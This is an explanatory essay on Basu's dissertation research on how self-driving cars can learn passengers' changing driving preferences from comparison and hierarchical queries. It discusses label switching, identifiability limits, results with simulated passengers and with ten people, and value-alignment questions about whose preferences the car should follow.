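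One drawback of the explanations was that some participants wanted to balance the features themselves. Participants overall showed no significant preference for having explanations. The researchers had also told everyone what the robot should do, so the study tested how well people can teach a goal they are given, whereas a passenger has to work out their own.

The approach has also spread beyond robotics. *RationalRewards* (2026) trains models to give written reasons when they judge AI-generated images, and its model predicted human preferences better than any open-source model that gives only a score.

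Basu's feature-query method assumes that the passenger has one fixed set of weights. If a passenger's priorities change when traffic builds up, the software treats the change as noise, even if the passenger has good reasons for it.

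## Preferences that change during a drive, and Basu's views on value alignment

Suppose the passenger of a self-driving car is content to slow down and let a driver merge from the next lane. The other driver cuts in closely and then drives slowly, so the passenger gets annoyed and wants to overtake. Software that learns one fixed set of weights may treat one of those two preferences as noise.

In *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, Basu, Bıyık and colleagues (2019) proposed that the car learn both preferences and what makes the passenger switch between them. They published the work at a robotics conference in Macau, and Basu's dissertation describes it at length.

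### How the car models a change of mood

Basu and colleagues called their model reward dynamics. It has one set of weights w for each mood and a rule for how the mood changes. They tested it with two moods, cooperative and competitive. Within each mood, noisy rationality applies as before, with that mood's weights.

The mood depends on the stretch of driving the passenger has just experienced. Each mood has a further set of weights, γ (gamma), which the software applies to the features φ (phi) of that stretch:

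P(next mood is j) = exp(γ_j · φ) / sum over all moods i of exp(γ_i · φ)

Suppose the two features are speed and closeness to other cars, and γ is (−1, 1) for the competitive mood and (1, −1) for the cooperative one. These numbers are invented. After a rude merge, with speed at 0.2 and closeness at 0.9, the passenger has an 80% chance of being in the competitive mood. After a smooth merge, with speed at 0.8 and closeness at 0.2, the chance is 23%.

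The full model also lets the designer make some mood changes more likely than others. For example, a defensive passenger might move to neutral more easily than straight to aggressive. The researchers tested a version that made all changes equally likely, which removes the current mood from the formula. A furious passenger is then as likely to be calm after the next smooth stretch as one who was calm all along, though real irritation probably lasts longer.

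The merging example doesn't prove that anyone's weights change. A passenger with fixed weights might yield when it causes little delay and overtake once stuck behind a slow car. To show a change of mood, researchers would need to present the same traffic after different experiences and get different answers.

### Hierarchical queries

An ordinary comparison query shows two short trajectories without any history, so it can't capture the effect of what came before. A hierarchical query has three steps:

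1. The passenger watches an opening clip, which is meant to set the mood, and gives no answer.
2. The passenger chooses between two trajectories that both continue from the clip.
3. The passenger chooses between two more trajectories, which continue from the one they have just chosen.

The software never observes the mood, so it averages over the two moods. Suppose a passenger would choose to overtake 90% of the time in the competitive mood and 20% of the time in the cooperative one. With the mood probabilities above, the software predicts that they will overtake 76% of the time after the rude merge and 36% after the smooth one. It then updates its probability distribution over all the weights by Bayes' rule and chooses the next query by volume removal.

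The name "hierarchical" overstates how much linking the two comparisons matters. The tested version ignores the current mood, so the probability of a pair of answers is the product of two separate probabilities, each depending on the preceding clip. The software would learn just as much from two unconnected comparisons preceded by the same clips. Linking them would add information only if moods persisted.

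### Why two moods are hard to separate

A passenger's answers can't determine which mood is "mood 1", because swapping both the reward weights and the γ weights of the two moods leaves the predicted answers unchanged. Statisticians call this label switching. It can ruin the software's estimate, which is an average over many plausible sets of weights. If the true moods have weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), and the software gives equal probability to both labellings, its average for each mood is (0.55, 0.45), which describes neither.

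Basu and colleagues prevented this by requiring the first number in γ to be larger for mood 1 than for mood 2, which allows only one of the two labellings. This works well if the moods differ clearly on that number. If the two values are close, a small error in the estimate can still reverse the labels.

Pairwise choices can also be ambiguous. If someone chooses A over B 60% of the time, they may have one reward function and answer noisily, or they may switch between a mood in which they strongly prefer A and one in which they prefer B. Zhao and colleagues had shown that pairwise comparisons cannot, in general, identify a mixture of reward functions. The opening clips should help because they change how likely each mood is, which should shift the answers. But Basu acknowledges that there is no theoretical guarantee of separating larger numbers of moods.

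### Results in simulation

The researchers first tested the method on simulated passengers who never made mistakes, using five driving features and a pool of 10,000 random hierarchical queries. They measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones in direction, where 1 is a perfect match. These are the averages for five sets of true weights after 600 queries:

| How the software chose queries | One mood's weights | Other mood's weights | Switching rule |
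|---|---|---|---|
| Active selection | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| At random | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Active selection clearly helped with only one of the two moods and made little difference to the other or to the switching rule. Even the better score for the harder mood, 0.74, corresponds to an angle of about 42 degrees between the learned and true weights.

The method also needs far too many answers. Each hierarchical query contains two comparisons, so 600 queries require 1,200 choices from a passenger who never errs. That is more than the roughly 1,000 comparisons Basu cites elsewhere in the dissertation to show how slow comparisons can be.

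Even when the simulated passengers made mistakes, the software learned the weights for both moods, and it learned them faster for the mood the passenger was in more often. The software was still slow to learn the switching rule. Basu attributes this to label switching, which the ordering had not fully prevented.

### Results with ten people

The researchers then tried the method on ten people. They used 50 hierarchical queries to learn a general starting point that represented legal driving, so the software did not have to learn the basics from each person. After learning each person's weights for two moods, they showed them an opening clip followed by five continuations. Two followed the learned weights, one for each mood. Two followed versions with moderate random changes, and one followed weights with much larger changes. The participants rated how much they would like to ride in each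 car.

Participants gave the highest ratings to the two learned trajectories, and the difference was statistically significant. This suggests that the software learned something about what people like. It doesn't show that the software learned much about each individual, because the researchers did not test a car that used only the general starting point. Most participants wanted to go fast and keep away from other cars, so a sensible car with no personal settings might have done as well.

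The study did not show that anyone's preferences changed with their mood. The two learned reward functions barely differed, with a gap in average reward of 6 to 12%, depending on the person. Participants sometimes preferred one and sometimes the other, but their ratings did not depend significantly on mood.

The gap in average reward is a poor measure of how similar two reward functions are. If two features both average 0.5, weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) give the same average reward but would often favour different trajectories. The weights themselves are better evidence, and Basu says they pointed in the same general direction for both moods.

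Basu's main explanation is that only a small share of possible reward functions produce legal driving. The software used most of its questions to narrow the search to those functions, and would have needed many more to distinguish between two moods within that range. Basu also concedes that the study failed to "capture the emotions that lead to preference changes", and calls for more realistic simulators. This second explanation seems at least as likely, because participants watched short clips from above, and seeing a stranger cut in front of a small orange car on a screen may not have annoyed them.

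Basu claimed more broadly that reward dynamics matches people's preferences more accurately than a single reward function. Neither the simulations nor the user study in the dissertation compares the two. The method imperfectly recovered the changing preferences assigned to simulated passengers, but whether real passengers have moods of this kind remained an open question.

### Later work on multiple reward functions

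In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) kept the model largely the same but allowed each step of a hierarchical query to offer more than two trajectories. Bıyık also stated the main claim more cautiously, writing that a changing reward function "may match" people's preferences more accurately.

Another approach in the same thesis drops the switching rule and asks people to rank several trajectories. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, had developed it for data that mixes several reward functions, either from different people or from one person doing different tasks. The software assumes that each ranking comes from one of the reward functions, with some unknown probability. It also assumes that the person picks a favourite by the noisy rationality rule, then a favourite among the rest, and so on until none are left.

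Rankings help because they show which preferences belong together. Suppose half of all answers favour overtaking over waiting, and half favour a narrow gap over a wide one. Separate comparisons don't show whether the people who want to overtake also accept narrow gaps, but a ranking does, because one person in one mood orders all the trajectories at once.

Bıyık adapts a theorem by Zhao and colleagues to give a condition under which rankings are enough to identify the reward functions. If people rank n trajectories at a time, the guarantee covers up to ⌊(n − 2)/2⌋! reward functions, where the brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark means factorial. To cover two reward functions, the guarantee therefore requires rankings of six trajectories. Fewer might work in practice, but ranking six driving clips is much harder than choosing between two.

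Myers and colleagues tested the method on a spacecraft-landing game and a real robot arm, with users who had different preferences. They found that it learned multiple reward functions efficiently, and that actively choosing the questions reduced the data it needed.

For a passenger whose mood changes, this approach can reveal that the person has two reward functions and how often each applies, but not which one applies now. Basu's switching rule was meant to identify the current one. The differences in the robot experiment were between people, so the experiment provides no evidence that one person's preferences change during a ride.

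### Who should decide what the car wants

Basu's views on value alignment start from the question of who should decide a robot's objective. Basu and colleagues point out in the introduction to their 2018 paper that a reward function written by a designer often omits something that becomes important in a new situation, with unintended results. But they give more weight to the principle that what a robot should pursue "is ultimately not up to its designer" and should be up to the end-user. On this view, even a designer who made no mistakes would have no right to choose a passenger's driving style.

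In the dissertation's last chapter, Basu adds that learning from how people generally behave is not enough either, because people differ in their preferences and circumstances. They also don't always know what they want, and the 2018 paper cites the 2017 study on this point. Basu concludes that the car should learn from each user by interacting with them.

Basu's two-player game, in which only the passenger knows the shared objective, is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced in 2016. The robot does well only if the person does, so it has a reason to find out what the person wants before acting on a guess. It can ask questions, and the person can choose actions that teach it.

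Solving such a game fully would require planning every question and answer in advance, accounting for what each player believes about the other. Basu avoids this by having the car choose one question at a time and by assuming that passengers don't know how it learns from them. In the original game, though, the person can deliberately teach.

Basu sees advantages in both arrangements. People who know they are teaching a car may choose a polite trajectory over the one they would enjoy, to seem more considerate than they are. But teaching might also make them think harder about what they want. Basu mentions other research in which people discover their preferences together with the robot, which would suit passengers who don't yet know what they want. Basu also suggests comparing different versions of the game.

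### Models of human error

Basu considers the assumption of noisy rationality a weak point of the research. The assumption treats mistakes as random, but people also make systematic ones, such as being too averse to risk or giving too much weight to the near future. In an emergency, they may not choose rationally at all.

One remedy would be to learn each person's errors along with their preferences. Basu notes that this is extremely difficult, citing a 2017 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann on the impossibility of deducing both from behaviour. The problem is visible in the noisy rationality formula, where the rationality coefficient β and the weights w appear only as a product. A passenger with weights w and a β of 2 gives the same answers as one with the opposite weights and a β of −2, who tends to choose what they like less. The second passenger is implausible, but ruling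 them out requires an assumption that can't be inferred from the answers.

A more realistic case is a passenger who always picks the slower trajectory. They may value caution, or they may value speed but overestimate the danger. A car that assumes the wrong bias could stray further from the person's wishes than one that assumes random noise, and Basu gives this risk as a reason for keeping the simpler model. That is reasonable for a first method, but the car would learn a nervous passenger's misjudgements as though they were values.

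Basu identifies the features as another limit, since a reward function can only be as good as its features. Neural networks could find features that describe driving more fully than seven hand-written ones, but these learned features would be harder to use in feature queries.

### Trust

Basu also values understandable questions because they can build trust. A car that asks whether speed or distance mattered more shows what it takes into account, without a separate explanation. In the 2018 study, participants rated the robot that asked such questions as more trustworthy. But they had already seen that it also drove more like they wanted, so some of the trust may have come from its driving.

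Basu connects trust with safety. A self-driving car that needs constant supervision loses much of its purpose, so it should recognise an unfamiliar situation, alert the person responsible and avoid sudden manoeuvres that would frighten them. To do that, it has to predict what would surprise its user. But trust is useful only if it is warranted, and the study did not test whether people trusted the car more when it was right than when it was wrong.

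### When the passenger's wishes endanger others

One objection to giving the passenger control is that other road users would bear part of the risk if a passenger in a hurry wanted to cut in, follow closely or refuse to let anyone merge. Basu introduces value alignment as a way for AI to act in society's best interest, but then sets out to align the car with its individual user, and these aims can conflict.

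The dissertation contains only a partial, indirect reply to this objection. Basu presents personalisation as a choice among trajectories that already meet safety constraints, such as not hitting cars or pedestrians. The studies followed this to some extent by excluding reward functions that rewarded crashing and keeping the altered trajectories in the ten-person study legal. Basu also declines to learn what passengers would want in an imminent accident, calling such preferences difficult and controversial to learn. For shared rides, Basu suggests using a population's preferences instead of one person's.

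This reply deals with crashes and illegal driving, but much of the risk on the road comes from driving that is legal and usually ends without a collision. Within these limits, distance to other cars is one feature among several in Basu's reward function. If a passenger gives it a low enough weight, the car will pass very close to someone else for a small gain in speed. A car could instead enforce a minimum distance whatever its passenger's weights, which would fit Basu's idea of choosing only among safe trajectories. Someone other than the passenger would then have to decide how much distance is enough, and the dissertation does not specify who.

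Reward dynamics makes the problem harder. Basu treats the weights for both moods as the passenger's true preferences, so a car that detects a competitive mood should drive competitively. But a passenger who has calmed down may wish the car had not retaliated against a rude driver. The model can predict which mood someone is in but cannot represent which mood they would want the car to follow.
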